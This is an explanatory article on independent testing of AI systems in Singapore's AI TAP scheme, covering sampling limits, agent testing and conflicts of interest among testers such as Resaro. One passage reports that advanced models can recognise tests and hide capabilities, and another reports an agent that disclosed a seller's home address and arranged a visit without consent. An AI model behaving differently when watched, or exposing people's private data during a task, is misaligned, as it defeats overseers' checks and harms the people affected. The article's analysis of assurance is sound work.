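Even a competent tester can examine only a sample of what a system will do. If a firm asks a hospital's medical chatbot 3,000 questions and finds no dangerous answers, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 3 divided by 3,000, or 0.1%, at 95% confidence. If patients ask 100,000 questions a month, the chatbot could still give up to about 100 dangerous answers. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones patients ask, which is hard to guarantee before patients have used the chatbot.

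The foundation's own guidance on AI TAP lists other things an assessment does not cover: risks that emerge later, differences between the tested system and the one in use, and problems when the system connects to another company's software. Partnership on AI and Resaro likewise concede that testing gives a "snapshot" of a system's performance and safety, not a long-term guarantee.

Resaro automates tests so they can be rerun after every change. Someone still has to add new questions as users find new ways to confuse the system. Tests that a client runs itself are also not independent. A hospital could get frequent and independent checks by letting the vendor run the routine tests and paying an outsider to set the questions, keep some secret, and repeat the test after major updates.

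AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, create a further difficulty because a correct final result may hide a harmful step. Ng described an agent that arranged an online sale but gave the buyer the seller's home address and set up a visit without the seller's knowledge. IMDA's new guide to testing agents, published on the same day as the list of accredited firms, therefore tells testers to examine the whole sequence of actions.

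Some advanced models can also recognise when they are being tested. Casper and Mindermann's research priorities include evaluations that still work when a model knows it is being tested and may hide what it can do. This is probably a small concern for an airline's search assistant. It is a bigger one for the military and critical infrastructure systems that Resaro now wants to test, if they are built on such models, because ordinary tests rely on the system behaving the same way when nobody is testing it.

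### How independent is the tester?

The usual reason for hiring an outside tester is to avoid a conflict of interest, and *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) prefers third parties for the same reason. BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, reports in *What is AI assurance* that members of the British public also distrust checks done only by profit-seeking developers, and care as much about who does the checking as about what is checked.

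But an outside firm has commercial interests too, because its client pays for the test and may not come back after a bad result. How much this matters depends on the client. A hospital deciding whether to buy a chatbot wants to hear about its faults before signing the contract, while a vendor looking for a favourable report to show its customers may prefer a more lenient tester.

Resaro also belongs to the foundation that accredited it, has helped develop the foundation's software and, like every accredited firm, can help shape future testing standards. The foundation is a subsidiary of a government body, and Temasek, which founded Resaro, is state-owned. Nothing suggests that these ties affected Resaro's accreditation or test results. The industry is small and has few experts, and the foundation would write worse standards without them. Resaro was also willing to publish an unflattering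 finding about the legal research tool, although its report did not name the client or give the scores.

Published conflict-of-interest rules would make these arrangements easier for outsiders to trust. The AI TAP criteria published before the launch cover competence, finances and capacity but do not mention conflicts of interest, and neither does AsiaOne's account of the launch. The foundation may have such rules in its agreements with firms. Resaro does not appear to have published its own conflict-of-interest policy.

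*Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, published by the non-profit Partnership on AI in the series to which Resaro contributes, makes more demanding proposals. It recommends that testing firms publish ethical standards, and that professional bodies investigate complaints, protect whistleblowers and remove members who break the rules. It also suggests that contracts could let an overseeing body inspect information about clients. Hallensleben represents Resaro in the working group that guides the series.

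The UK is considering similar measures. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the government's technology department, includes a plan for a voluntary code of ethics. In *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, the accountancy body ICAEW describes one option under which the national accreditation service would assess a firm's impartiality as well as its competence.

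Testing firms may welcome such rules, partly because the rules could keep out cheaper rivals. Avani Desai runs Schellman, an American firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and she disclosed that interest in an opinion article in *Schellman CEO* under the line "Who audits the AI auditors?" (Desai, 2026). AI TAP could similarly require every accredited firm to disclose with each test report who paid for the test and whether the tester and the client share an owner.
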